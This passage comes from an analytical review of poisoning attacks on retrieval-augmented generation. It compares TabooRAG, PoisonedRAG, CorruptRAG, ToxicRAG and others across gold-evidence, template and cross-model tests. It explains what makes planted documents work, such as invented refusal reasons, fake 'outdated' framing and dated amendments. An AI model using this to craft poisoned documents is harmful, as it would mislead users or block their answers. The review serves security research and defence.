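TabooRAG depends on the attacker's guess of k, the number of documents the target retrieves. This guess sets how many competing documents the attacker invents, with four for a guess of five, ten for a guess of ten, and none for a guess of one. An attacker who guesses five when the target uses k = 10 has tested the document against four competitors, but it will face nine. The best test would be to tune separate sets of documents for k = 3, 5 and 10 and then try each set at all three values. The difference between matched and mismatched pairs would show how much a wrong guess weakens the attack.

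The same test would be even more informative for Joint-GCG, which tunes its token string alongside the real top five documents. Raising k to ten would keep those documents and add five that were absent during tuning. Such strings already lost much of their effect when tuned alongside invented documents, so a string tuned at k = 5 could also become much less effective at k = 10, even though the retriever still returns it.

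## Does the attack still work when correct evidence is in the context?

Some attacks work nearly as well when the model also reads the correct evidence, while others mostly fail. When Li and colleagues added the missing gold documents to the context by hand, the average attack success rate of PoisonedRAG's blocking version fell from 44% to 8%, while TabooRAG's fell only from 68% to 63%. An attacker cannot know which genuine documents the target will retrieve. If an attack works only when the gold documents are absent, a target with a retriever that finds them may defeat it even if it also retrieves the poisoned document.

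### Displacement and persuasion

An attack can succeed by displacement, where the poisoned document pushes a gold document out of the top k, or by persuasion, where the gold document is still in the context but the poisoned one changes the answer.

The ranking limits how much an attack can displace. Suppose a gold document would rank r-th without the attack, with r no larger than k, and a of the poisoned documents rank above it. The gold document drops out of the context if

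r + a > k

When the retriever returns five documents (k = 5), one planted document can push out a gold document only from fifth place. PoisonedRAG in its standard form plants five documents, which can push out every gold document if they all rank higher.

The ordinary ASR does not distinguish the two routes. If g is the share of attacked questions with a gold document in the context, then

ASR = g × ASR(gold present) + (1 − g) × ASR(gold absent)

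Suppose the gold document is in the context for half of the questions (g = 0.5) and the ASR is 44%. The attack may succeed on 44% of questions whether or not the gold document is present, or it may succeed on 88% of the questions without the gold document and on none of the questions with it.

*Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) covers seven attacks on NQ and MS-MARCO and reports a strong correlation between the retrieval of poisoned documents and the attack success rate (ASR). This correlation does little to show whether the attacks work by adding false claims or by displacing other documents, because each extra poisoned document does both.

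A blocking attack can succeed just by displacing the correct evidence from the context. In their experiments, Li and colleagues prompt the model to reply "I don't know" when the retrieved text has no answer, and they count that reply as a successful block. Five documents that repeat the question and contain nothing useful could therefore block an answer. A misleading attack also needs a source for the attacker's answer.

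### Adding the gold documents by hand

Li and colleagues took the contexts retrieved under attack on NQ and added every missing gold document. They left the poisoned documents in place, so attack recall did not change. The averages in the table cover nine target language models.

| Attack | Average ASR, as retrieved | Average ASR, gold added | GPT-5.2, as retrieved | GPT-5.2, gold added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
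| PoisonedRAG, blocking variant | 43.7% | 7.7% | 42.8% | 3.7% |
| AuthChain, blocking variant | 31.1% | 21.6% | 26.1% | 19.4% |
| Jamming | 32.9% | 20.5% | 21.5% | 10.2% |
| MutedRAG | 19.5% | 13.5% | 5.6% | 0.9% |
| WDoS | 37.1% | 35.9% | 25.0% | 23.1% |
| TabooRAG | 68.3% | 63.2% | 76.3% | 77.8% |

Adding correct evidence cut the successes of PoisonedRAG's blocking version on GPT-5.2 from about 46 in 108 questions to four. In *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026), only 115 to 127 passages were needed to cover all the gold documents for 100 NQ questions, or about 1.2 per question. One genuine passage was therefore usually enough to defeat four or five planted ones, so these models were not simply following the majority of their documents.

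Li and colleagues conclude that PoisonedRAG relies on replacing the gold documents. This seems right for the blocking version, but it may be less true of the original misleading version, which they did not test this way. The misleading version's planted texts contain an answer, so they might compete better with the gold documents than texts that lead only to a refusal.

Adding the gold evidence lowered TabooRAG's attack success rate (ASR) by about five percentage points on average. The largest drop was on Qwen3-32B, from 65.1% to 52.7%. The small rise on GPT-5.2 is within the attack's usual variation between runs. The retriever found TabooRAG's document on 82.4% of questions, which implies that the document still blocked GPT-5.2 about 94% of the time when it was in the context with the gold evidence.

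This test is harsher on the attacks than just restoring the gold documents they displaced. AuthChain and Jamming each plant one document, which can push out at most a gold document in fifth place, yet both lost about a third of their successes. Some gold documents were probably never in the top five, and the system answered from other passages before the attack. Adding those documents makes the context stronger than it was before the attack, which is why Li and colleagues call the test a worst case.

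### Why a reason not to answer competes differently

A gold document that names Sam Altman as the head of OpenAI contradicts a planted text that names Tim Cook, so each gold document is evidence against the planted text.

TabooRAG's document gives the model an invented reason to withhold the answer, such as a legal restriction, rather than a competing answer. That restriction could still apply when the gold document is entirely correct, so better evidence makes the model more confident in the answer without settling whether the model should give it.

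WDoS supports this explanation. It inserts a false warning that the retrieved text is distorted, with an instruction to refuse, and it kept 97% of its average ASR when Li and colleagues added the gold documents. WDoS uses a fixed template with no tuning, so an attack can work alongside real gold documents without the tuning against invented ones that TabooRAG uses.

MutedRAG is a partial counterexample. Its harmful instruction does not contradict the gold documents either, but its average ASR fell by almost a third, and its successes on GPT-5.2 fell from six to one. A document probably also needs to give the model a reason connected to the question. However, the six attacks differ in many other ways, and Li and colleagues tested this only on NQ.

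They also checked whether TabooRAG's "I don't know" replies came from a lack of information. They took 212 such replies, removed the template's instruction to use that phrase, and reran the same questions and contexts. The model refused explicitly in 206 cases, which they interpret as protective refusal. But a model that lacks information might also decline in its own words without the set phrase. I find the gold-document test more convincing because the model still withholds the answer when it is in the context.

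### Adding correct texts to the collection

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, added correct texts to the collection instead of the context. The poisoned texts then had to compete with them for a place in the top k and then for influence on the answer. The table compares the original NQ collection with a medium-sized expansion.

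| Attack | Planted texts retrieved, original | Planted texts retrieved, expanded | ASR, original | ASR, expanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG (black-box) | 96% | 48% | 62% | 11% |
| CorruptRAG, fixed template | 86% | 7% | 89% | 14% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten by a language model | 95% | 40% | 88% | 50% |

The retrieval figures are F1 scores. Some attacks in the benchmark score 1.00, which is possible only if the attacker plants as many texts as the system retrieves, so the F1 score is also the poisoned share of the context. On the original collection, that share is close to 100% for two of these attacks, which leaves almost no room for correct evidence. We can therefore infer little from their high ASRs there about how well they would work when correct evidence is present.

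On the expanded collection, PoisonedRAG text still made up nearly half of the context, but the attack succeeded on only 11% of questions. The rewritten CorruptRAG text made up slightly less of it and succeeded on 50%. Like TabooRAG, the CorruptRAG text lets the model accept the gold documents as genuine without answering from them, in this case by describing them as outdated.

CorruptRAG's fixed template seems to have failed mainly at retrieval. If the attacker planted the usual five texts per question, a 7% retrieval rate means that about one planted text was retrieved for every three questions. An ASR of 14% is quite high for so few retrieved texts.

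These averages can hide differences between questions. PoisonedRAG's texts may have filled the context for some questions and been absent for others. The hand-made contexts in Li and colleagues' test avoid this problem because every question has both correct and poisoned documents whenever the retriever finds the poison.

### What removing passages can show

Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, ran the misleading version of PoisonedRAG on 100 questions each from NQ and HotpotQA, with Contriever as the retriever, k = 5 and Llama-3-8B as the generator. They then removed passages from the context and reran the model without retrieving replacements.

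With five planted passages per NQ question, 92 responses contained the attacker's answer. For 90 of those questions, the response had not contained it before the attack. Removing all the planted passages removed the attacker's answer in 87 of the 90 cases. Dahal and Xiong also left in only one planted passage at a time, and a single passage was enough in 91 of the 92 successful cases.

The first result confirms that the wrong answers came from the planted passages, and the second shows that one planted passage was usually enough. Neither result shows whether the attack works against gold evidence, because five planted passages leave room for few genuine ones at k = 5. Removing four of the planted passages does not bring genuine ones back, so the remaining passage usually has none to compete with.

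PoisonedRAG's generation condition requires each text to work alone, and 91 out of 92 is close to meeting it. The removal test shows that this property carried over to Llama-3-8B, but a text that works alone can still fail when the context also contains one gold document.

The runs with a single planted passage are more informative, because up to four genuine passages remained in the context. The attacker's answer appeared in 64 NQ answers and 60 HotpotQA answers. But when a language model judged whether each answer endorsed the attacker's claim, the counts fell to 42 and 35. Answers often mentioned the false claim without endorsing it, which string matching counts as a success. The judge's verdict was uncertain for nine HotpotQA answers, so the true HotpotQA count could be somewhat higher. The genuine passages did not always include a gold document.

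#### When correct evidence helps the attacker

Gold documents can help the attack. Suppose a user asks where the director of a film was born. A genuine passage names the director, and a planted passage gives a false birthplace for the director. The planted passage is useful only if the context also includes the genuine one, which links the director to the film.

Dahal and Xiong call this split knowledge and tested it on 311 HotpotQA questions. They ran the model with the genuine and planted passages together, with each alone and with neither, keeping the other retrieved passages in every run. A case is strict if the attacker's answer appears only when both passages are present.

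| Retriever and generator | Attacker's answer appeared | Planted passage was enough alone | Strict cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever, Llama-3-8B | 27 | 17 | 7 |
| BGE, Llama-3-8B | 18 | 12 | 2 |
| Contriever, Llama-3.1-70B | 18 | 14 | 0 |

Even in the best case for the attacker, only about 2% of the questions were strict successes. The attack had no strict successes against the larger model. This is unlikely to be because the model couldn't combine passages, since without the attack it matched the reference answer exactly on 111 questions, compared with 53 for the smaller model. It may have used its own knowledge to reject the false step.

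### How often poisoned and correct documents meet

Whether an attack works alongside gold evidence matters only if the two often appear together. Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, using 300 queries from SciFact, a set of scientific claims, and 323 from NFCorpus, a medical collection. They planted five documents per query, each repeating the query with some text appended, and looked at the top ten results. They tested only retrieval and did not have a model generate answers.

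With a hybrid retriever, the top ten results contained both poison and at least one relevant document for 54.7% of the attacked SciFact queries, and poison but no relevant document for 45.3%. On NFCorpus, the shares were 54.5% and 36.5%.

The share of queries with no relevant document after the attack overstates how often the attack displaced evidence, because the retriever had missed the evidence for 33.7% of SciFact queries before the attack. When the retriever had found relevant documents for a SciFact query, at least one remained in the context alongside the poison in about 83% of cases. On NFCorpus, the figure was about 89%.

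The number of planted documents made a large difference. The table shows the share of queries with at least one relevant document in the top ten.

| Planted documents per query | SciFact | NFCorpus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.3% | 62.2% |
| 1 | 64.7% | 60.7% |
| 3 | 59.3% | 57.3% |
| 5 | 54.7% | 55.1% |

One planted document almost never removed all the correct evidence from the context, as the ranking formula above suggests. An attacker who plants one document should therefore expect the context to still contain whatever correct evidence the retriever normally finds.

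These rates depend on k = 10, which leaves at least five places for genuine documents. When Sung and colleagues planted documents for all 300 SciFact queries in one collection, the share of queries that still retrieved a relevant document fell to 41.0%, because documents planted for other queries also took up places. The relevance labels are incomplete, so some documents counted as irrelevant may contain useful evidence.

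#### A system with twenty chunks in the context

*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) studied a system with more room for correct evidence and also recorded its answers. LightRAG retrieves text chunks and searches a graph of entities and relations that a language model extracts from the documents. The collection contained UK building regulations, the context held up to 20 chunks, and the attack used PoisonedRAG's format on 150 questions.

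The system cited the planted passage in every answer even when the attacker planted only one. Planting five passages instead of one raised their share of the cited references from about 22% to 42%. The share of answers with none of the correct values rose from 37% to 61%, and the share that gave the attacker's value instead rose from 13% to 24%. Since the system already retrieved the planted passage every time when there was only one, the extra successes came from the mix of documents in the context.

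He concludes that the poison joined the correct evidence instead of replacing it. The reference counts support this less strongly than they first appear to. The count of other references excludes only the passages planted for the question being asked, so it may include some planted for the other 74 questions in the same index. That could explain why the count rose from about 3.5 to 7 per answer as the attacker planted more, since extra poison should not attract genuine references. The conclusion is still plausible, because five passages can fill only a quarter of a 20-chunk context.

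The gap between 61% and 24% means that in more than a third of the answers, the correct value disappeared without the attacker's value replacing it. Some of these answers may have been refusals or given a third value. Counting only the answers that gave the attacker's value would miss this damage.

### Which source does the model follow?

When sources disagree, a model could follow the majority, the most recent source, the most authoritative source or what it learned in training. Pereira and colleagues note that models differ in how strongly they rely on retrieved text and how easily repeated claims change their answers. In the experiments above, repetition helped the attacker in LightRAG, but in the test of PoisonedRAG's blocking version, four or five repetitions usually failed when the context also held one gold document.

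Presenting the false document as more recent seems to work better. In a small separate experiment, He planted fabricated 2026 amendments to three building rules, and all 18 answers collected gave the false value as the current rule. For one staircase, a typical answer gave the true minimum width of 800 mm as the 2019 requirement, then stated that an amendment had raised it to 900 mm. Assigning the two values to different years let the model treat both documents as correct.

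Under He's scoring rules, no attack in this experiment counted as successful, because the answers still contained the true value. Many of these answers were scored as correct, although a reader who followed them would have built the wrong staircase. In Dahal and Xiong's experiments, string matching instead overcounts successful attacks, because it includes answers that mention the false claim only to question it. When the context contains both the true and the false answer, models often report both, so researchers have to judge which one the response tells the reader to use.

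ToxicRAG tests the same idea on a larger scale. The attack plants a single document that states the accepted answer, describes invented events that made it obsolete, and cites several authorities that supposedly support the new answer. Lu and colleagues kept only the genuine passages linked to their 100 target questions, which left 115 to 127 passages for NQ and 200 for HotpotQA. With so few passages on other subjects, the retriever should nearly always return the gold documents, and one planted document can displace very little. The ASR was still 86–91% on NQ and 74–80% on HotpotQA.

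This suggests that a claimed update can mislead a model even when the correct evidence is present. It is less clear how much the elaborate story adds, because the best of four simpler single-document attacks was never more than 11 points behind. The four target models were small (about 4 to 8 billion parameters), and larger models may be harder to mislead.

Dates and other details may also make a claim more credible, but the evidence is mixed. Li and colleagues tested TabooRAG with a plausibility filter that screened each document before indexing. When they removed the timestamps from the documents, the pass rate fell by about three points and the ASR on GPT-5.2 fell by seven, from 75.0% to 67.6%, so the dates seem to have had some effect on the model itself. Removing all the specific details cut the ASR to 11.1%, which Li and colleagues take as evidence that such details are essential, but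 the filter had rejected most of those documents. Of the roughly 16 that passed, 12 still blocked the answer, about the same proportion as with the full details. The details clearly helped the documents pass the filter, but 16 cases are too few to tell whether they also helped persuade GPT-5.2.

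## How far do the prompt template and the language model matter?

On average, changing the prompt template or language model lowers the attack success rate (ASR) of a well-written prose attack by a few percentage points, but it removes most of an optimised string's effect. When Li and colleagues gave nine models a different general-purpose template, TabooRAG's average ASR fell from 68% to 65%, while Jamming's fell from 33% to 8%. Changing the language model lowered TabooRAG's ASR by about seven points on average, while Joint-GCG kept only about a fifth of its gain from tuning. Individual models often differ widely from these averages, and the tests cover a narrow range of templates.

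### How templates differ

A template sets the order of the question and the documents. It can also include instructions on whether the model should use its own knowledge, when it should decline to answer and how far it should trust the documents. The table compares Li and colleagues' three templates with the one from Hu and colleagues' Confundo experiments and the target's template in *PIDP-Attack* (2026), another study of RAG poisoning.

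| Template | Use of the documents | When to say "I don't know" | Other instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabooRAG tests, default | Answer from them | If the model cannot find the answer | Be short |
| TabooRAG tests, general | Use them to answer | If the model does not know the answer | Do not invent an answer; be concise |
| TabooRAG tests, safety-focused | Use them to answer | If the model does not know the answer | Be helpful; avoid harmful, biased or false content |
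| PIDP tests | Answer strictly from them | If the answer is not in them | None |
| Confundo tests | No instruction | No instruction | None |

All five put the documents before the question, and none includes a warning that a document may be malicious. Li and colleagues note that the prompts in earlier work on PoisonedRAG, AuthChain, Jamming and MutedRAG also instructed the model to answer from the retrieved text or else say "I don't know". Much of the published evidence therefore comes from systems with very similar templates.

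The order could matter because most language models process each word using only the words before it. If the documents come first, the model processes them without the question. A poisoned document that restates the question supplies it early, which might give that document an advantage over the other documents. Putting the question first would remove that advantage, but none of these studies tests this.

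Telling the model to use only the retrieved documents should help a misleading attack, because the model may no longer use its own knowledge to reject a false claim. It should also help a blocking attack that displaces the gold documents, because the model must decline to answer even if it knows the answer.

If the prompt allows the model to say "I don't know", the model could refuse to answer when its sources conflict, instead of giving a wrong answer. A misleading attack would then fail, but a blocking attack would succeed. TabooRAG hardly depends on this permission, because when Li and colleagues removed it, the models still refused nearly every time, in their own words.

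Warning the model in the prompt about untrusted text has a similar trade-off. The warning should make the model less likely to accept a planted claim, but the model may refuse more harmless questions if it discounts all its sources.

### One attack, three templates

Li and colleagues tuned TabooRAG with the default template, then switched the target to each of the other two templates, leaving the retriever and the language model unchanged. The table shows the ASR on NQ, with Jamming included for comparison. They tuned Jamming's strings separately on each target.

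| Target model | TabooRAG, default | TabooRAG, general | TabooRAG, safety | Jamming, default | Jamming, general | Jamming, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 61.6% | 60.5% | 81.0% | 63.7% | 14.3% | 9.5% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 69.6% | 65.2% | 61.6% | 49.4% | 4.3% | 5.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 63.8% | 62.8% | 72.3% | 21.9% | 6.6% | 5.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.1% | 50.0% | 55.5% | 26.8% | 3.4% | 4.1% |
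| Qwen3.5-9B | 63.2% | 60.6% | 58.4% | 29.8% | 7.3% | 6.6% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 69.3% | 64.0% | 56.8% | 25.3% | 15.2% | 11.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.2% | 72.5% | 80.5% | 29.7% | 8.7% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.4% | 71.5% | 74.8% | 27.6% | 7.3% | 4.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.3% | 77.8% | 77.8% | 21.5% | 9.3% | 3.7% |

TabooRAG's average ASR barely changed under these templates, but its ASR on some individual models changed a lot. The general template lowered it by 15 points on Qwen3-32B, and the safety-focused template raised it by 19 points on Llama-3-8B. Repeated runs have a standard deviation of about two points, so noise is unlikely to explain these changes. An attacker who relied on the average could therefore badly misjudge the attack's success on a particular model.

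Li and colleagues suggest that stronger safety prompting can amplify TabooRAG because it makes the model more alert to the invented risk. With stronger safety prompting, the attack success rate rose on four of the nine models, though by only 1.5 points on GPT-5.2, and fell on the other five.

The safety-focused template might also make a model refuse more often without any attack. The percentages are consistent with the same question counts under all three templates, so Li and colleagues probably kept the questions that each model could answer under the default one. Any refusal caused by the new template alone would then be counted as a success for the attack. Under the Jamming attack, Llama-3-8B refused only 9.5% of questions with the safety-focused template, even though the retriever returned nearly all of Jamming's documents. The template alone can therefore explain at most about half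 of TabooRAG's 19-point gain.

Jamming lost about three quarters of its successes under the general template and four fifths under the safety-focused one. This suggests that its strings depended on the exact text around them, since they were designed to trigger refusals on safety grounds and lost most of their effect even under a template that stresses safety.

The next table gives averages over the nine models for all six attacks.

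| Attack | Default | General | Safety-focused |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabooRAG | 68.3% | 65.0% | 68.7% |
| PoisonedRAG, blocking variant | 43.7% | 40.9% | 31.3% |
| WDoS | 37.1% | 34.8% | 34.7% |
| Jamming | 32.9% | 8.5% | 6.5% |
| AuthChain, blocking variant | 31.1% | 24.5% | 29.7% |
| MutedRAG | 19.5% | 18.1% | 19.4% |

WDoS was as stable as TabooRAG without any tuning, so prose does not need a search on a surrogate to be robust to a new template. The ASR of PoisonedRAG's blocking variant fell more under the safety-focused template, from 42.8% to 13.0% on GPT-5.2. The cause is hard to identify because that template changes several instructions at once. It instructs the model to be as helpful as possible as well as safe, and it drops the request for a short answer.

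These results provide little evidence about templates that differ more, because all three versions put the documents first and permit "I don't know". The test also covers only blocking attacks.

### Prompts that ask for doubt or reasoning

Few controlled studies compare prompts under attack. *Towards More Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024) gave models an adversarial passage with either a neutral or a skeptical prompt. The skeptical prompt generally improved the answers of the stronger models, including GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama-70b and Claude. Even so, the models did worse with an adversarial passage than with no documents at all, so they were not fully ignoring the passage.

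The wording of the user's question can matter too. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) found that the framing of health questions changed how well models handled misleading evidence. Operators can't control how users phrase their questions, so even a carefully tested template may give different results with real users.

Asking the model to reason more may help against some attacks and not others. *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026) tested single-document attacks against InstructRAG, a defence that has the model reason about the retrieved documents before it answers. Attacks that openly contradicted the correct answer did worse. The paper's own attack, MONOLOGUE, which accepts the correct answer and then presents the false one as a revision, succeeded on 50–75% of questions across three datasets.

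On MS-MARCO, MONOLOGUE's attack success rate without a defence was 40%. If this figure and the one with the reasoning step use the same measure, the reasoning step raised the rate by at least ten points. One possible reason is that a model told to reconcile its sources adopts the explanation already written in the planted document.

### Nine surrogates and nine targets

Li and colleagues tested transfer between language models by tuning a separate set of TabooRAG documents on each of nine surrogate models and planting every set in systems that used each of the same nine as the target. GPT-5.2 wrote all the documents, and the surrogate only determined which ones passed the refusal test. The table summarises the 81 results on NQ. Its last two columns exclude cases where the surrogate and target are the same model.

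| Model | ASR on itself | As surrogate: average on the other eight | As target: average from the other eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 77.6% | 72% | 57% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 58.0% | 53% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 54.0% | 53% | 63% |
| Qwen3-32B | 73.3% | 72% | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.0% | 63% | 62% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 68.8% | 65% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.2% | 67% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 65.9% | 64% | 59% |
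| GPT-5.2 | 90.7% | 60% | 72% |

The attack success rate averaged 70.5% when the surrogate and target were the same model and 63.3% when they differed. Every model appears equally often as surrogate and as target in both averages, so the seven-point gap is a fair estimate of how much the success rate drops when the attacker guesses the wrong model.

The choice of surrogate model mattered more than whether it matched the target. Documents tuned on Llama-3-8B or Qwen3-32B blocked an average of 72% of questions on other models, compared with 53% for documents tuned on Ministral or Gemma. For six of the nine targets, at least one other surrogate worked better than the target itself. On Gemma, for example, documents tuned on Gemma blocked 54.0% of questions, while those tuned on Llama-3-8B blocked 70.1%.

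Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-32B were also the two hardest models to block. TabooRAG's search stops at the first document that passes, so using a surrogate that is harder to block may produce a stronger document. This can't be the whole explanation, because Ministral and Gemma were about average in how hard they were to block but produced the weakest documents as surrogates.

In the most striking contrast, documents tuned on Llama-3-8B blocked GPT-5.2 on 83.3% of questions, while those tuned on GPT-5.2 blocked Llama-3-8B on 53.7%. The averages in the table account for most of this difference, because documents tuned on Llama-3-8B tend to block well and GPT-5.2 is easy to block. Adding those two effects to the overall mean gives about 81%, and the same calculation in the other direction gives 54%, so a special relationship between the two models isn't needed to explain the asymmetry.

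Attacks transferred between models of the same family, such as the two DeepSeek models, had an ASR only about one point higher than the averages predict.

#### The model that writes the documents

The 83.3% figure overstates how well an attacker could do with Llama-3-8B alone, because GPT-5.2 wrote those documents. When Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-32B writing the documents, the figure fell to 62.0%. The average ASR on GPT-5.2 across the other eight surrogates fell from 72% to 61%, although the average over all mismatched pairs stayed at 63%.

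GPT-5.2 may be good at inventing reasons that it would itself accept. But the ASR on DeepSeek-V3.2, which had written none of the documents, also fell by nine points. The gap between matched and mismatched pairs halved to 3.5 points, so part of the original gap came from GPT-5.2's strong results against itself.

Each target also has its own set of questions that it could answer without an attack, with 108 for GPT-5.2 and apparently 147 for Llama-3-8B. GPT-5.2 may look easy to block partly because its questions are different.

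None of the nine models is from the Claude or Gemini families. Models newer than GPT-5.2 are now in use, and these rates may not hold for them.

### Misleading attacks on unfamiliar models

Joint-GCG loses most of the benefit of tuning when the target's language model differs from the one used for tuning. Wang and colleagues tested transfer between Llama3-8B and Qwen2-7B, and the ASR was 41% in both directions. By the retained-gain measure used above for retrievers, 18% of the gain remained on Llama3 and 22% on Qwen2.

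Even this remainder may come from retrieval rather than from the documents' effect on the model. BGE was the retriever in every case, and it returned 70% of the untuned documents and 99% of the tuned ones, regardless of which model then used them. Dividing each ASR by the matching retrieval rate gives the following estimates of how often an attack succeeds once its document is retrieved.

| Target model | Untuned | Tuned on the other model | Tuned on the target's model |
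|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 44% | 41% | 88% |
| Qwen2-7B | 39% | 41% | 93% |

Once retrieved, documents tuned on a language model other than the target's worked about as well as untuned ones. This estimate is rough, because the newly retrieved documents may belong to harder questions and some answers may match the attacker's by accident. Still, it suggests that the search found strings that help get documents into the context of any system with this retriever, but do almost nothing to make a different language model give the attacker's answer.

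On GPT-4o, tuning on either open model raised the attack success rate by only two points, even though the share of documents retrieved rose by 29 points. Wang and colleagues take the gain as evidence that optimisation transfers even to commercial models, but better retrieval alone might have produced a larger one.

Wang and colleagues also tested ordinary GCG, which tunes only for the answer. Documents tuned with it on Qwen2 scored 29% on Llama3, slightly below the 31% for untuned documents.

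Hu and colleagues trained Confundo with a very small surrogate, Qwen3-0.6b, and tested it on larger Qwen3 models and on other families, including DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its ASR stayed between 86% and 92%, at least 22 points above the earlier attacks. None of these targets matches the surrogate, so the results don't show how much was lost in transfer, but the narrow range suggests that the choice of target model mattered little.

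The Harry Potter questions may have helped. One asks which house now has the ball in a particular match. A model could hardly have learned that in training, so it has no learned answer that conflicts with the planted one. The health study mentioned above found that models were more robust on Covid-19 questions than on general health questions, probably because their training data contained so much pandemic misinformation. Differences between models may therefore matter more when some of them have already learned the answer.

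PoisonedRAG's prose passages also transfer well across language models, although the attack plants five per question. When Li and colleagues ran its original misleading version on MS-MARCO, the attack success rate was between 48.5% and 58.8% on all nine models. A larger model gave little protection in Dahal and Xiong's tests, where Llama-3.1-70B's response contained the attacker's answer on 95 HotpotQA questions, and in every case one planted passage was enough on its own.

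### Attacks that fail on newer models

Some attacks do much worse on newer models for reasons unrelated to transfer. MutedRAG blocked Llama-3-8B on 74.8% of NQ questions and GPT-5.2 on 5.6%, while Jamming's rate fell from 63.7% to 21.5%. Li and colleagues tuned Jamming on each target in turn, and MutedRAG involves no tuning, so neither attack could have overfit to a different surrogate model.

The figures measure how well each model resists a particular kind of text. Li and colleagues conclude that newer models increasingly ignore meaningless strings and generic malicious instructions. For MutedRAG, though, the results show a gap between Llama-3-8B and the other models, none of which exceeded 20%, more than a steady decline.

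Testing on only one old model can therefore mislead in a different way from overfitting. MutedRAG outperformed TabooRAG on Llama-3-8B, where TabooRAG scored 61.6%, but TabooRAG's ASR was at least 44 points higher on each of the other eight models.

### Do models share reasons to refuse?

Li and colleagues attribute TabooRAG's transfer to what they call alignment homogeneity. Developers train different models to refuse similar kinds of request, such as those involving physical harm, social bias or legal risk. If the models learn similar criteria, an invented risk that makes one model refuse should often make another refuse too.

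To test this, they checked whether the same documents succeed on the same models more often than chance. Let Y be 1 if a document blocks a model and 0 if it does not, and let p be that model's ASR on the dataset. Subtracting p from Y removes differences in how easy each model is to block. They then computed the correlation between every pair of models and took the largest eigenvalue of the resulting matrix, λ₁, which measures the strongest pattern across all the models.

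With M models and the same correlation r between every pair,

λ₁ = 1 + (M − 1) · r

so λ₁ would be 1 if the models were unrelated and M if they always agreed. Random variation pushes it a little above 1, and simulations with independent models gave a threshold that chance exceeds 5% of the time. The last column below uses the formula to turn each result into an approximate average correlation.

| Cases analysed | Models | Documents | λ₁ | Chance threshold | Approximate r |
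|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 9 | 330 | 3.291 | 1.371 | 0.29 |
| Valid results from all nine models | 9 | 200 | 3.330 | 1.438 | 0.29 |
| Without the surrogate, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8 | 326 | 2.978 | 1.354 | 0.28 |
| One model per family | 6 | 324 | 2.410 | 1.280 | 0.28 |
| NQ only | 9 | 123 | 3.573 | 1.644 | 0.32 |
| MS-MARCO only | 9 | 118 | 3.362 | 1.613 | 0.30 |
| HotpotQA only | 9 | 89 | 2.934 | 1.819 | 0.24 |

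The models clearly tend to fail on the same documents, and the correlation is almost unchanged with only one model from each family. But it is moderate, at 0.29, so there are still many cases in which one model refuses and another answers.

A second test used results from other model families to predict which documents would block a given model. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen success ranks above a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It averaged 0.803 and ranged from 0.630 to 0.936 across the 27 combinations of model and dataset.

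#### The shared retriever

All nine target systems use the same retriever, which could create such a correlation without any shared criteria. If the retriever misses a document, the attack fails on every model at once. Suppose that the models were otherwise independent, with recall ρ and success given retrieval s. The correlation between any two would be

r = (1 − ρ) · s / (1 − ρ · s)

TabooRAG's recall on NQ (ρ = 0.82) and its average success given retrieval (s = 0.83) give an r of about 0.46. Missed documents alone could therefore produce a stronger correlation than the one observed.

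The main eigenvalue analysis avoids this problem because it includes only documents the retriever returned. The HotpotQA result is a useful check because the pattern remained even though TabooRAG's recall there was 100%.

It is less clear whether the AUROC controls for retrieval. It uses the 200 cases with valid results from all nine models, and Li and colleagues do not say whether the retriever returned the document in every case. The eigenvalue for these cases is close to the one in the main analysis, which suggests that the retriever missed few documents. Calculating the AUROC only from cases where the retriever returned the document would remove this uncertainty.

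#### Other reasons for agreement

The nine models also read the same neighbouring documents. If those contain weak evidence for the correct answer, every model may be easier to block, whatever its refusal criteria, which would make the models fail together. Some invented risks may also be better written than others, which would have the same effect.

Li and colleagues tried to rule out the possibility that certain words or phrases in the question and document drive the result. They predicted each outcome from word and phrase counts, removed that prediction and repeated the analysis. The eigenvalue was almost unchanged, at 3.331. But within a given dataset and model, the counts predicted outcomes no better than guessing (average AUROC 0.472), so removing their prediction could hardly have changed the result.

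Measurements of the models' internal activations more directly support the claim that TabooRAG triggers something like a safety refusal in each model, though they do not show that the models share the same criteria. In five open models, Li and colleagues found a direction in the activations that separates requests the model refuses from those it answers. TabooRAG's contexts moved the activations of all five models towards refusal, often past the boundary between harmless and harmful requests. On the more capable models, Jamming, MutedRAG and WDoS produced activations closer to those for harmless requests.

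The misleading documents in Confundo and PoisonedRAG work on many models without triggering any refusal, so clear prose that several models can understand may be enough for an attack to transfer. Shared refusal criteria could still explain why an invented risk, in particular, works on so many models.

A better test would compare safety-trained models with versions of the same models without that training. If TabooRAG lost most of its effect on the versions without safety training but a misleading attack did not, shared refusal training would be the likely cause. Repeating the correlation analysis with the gold documents added to every context would show how much of the agreement comes from weak evidence.

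## Which changes to the pipeline protect the target?

Few pipeline changes protect a target against many kinds of attack. The two that did best in published tests seem to work largely by making the model rely less on retrieved documents. One of them, FLARE, skips retrieval when the model is confident. It cut PoisonedRAG's attack success rate (ASR) on NQ from 62% to 11%, but only 65% of its answers were correct, compared with 82% for an ordinary system that was not under attack. An unusual configuration can also defeat an attack, but often only until the attacker expects it.

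### Unusual configurations

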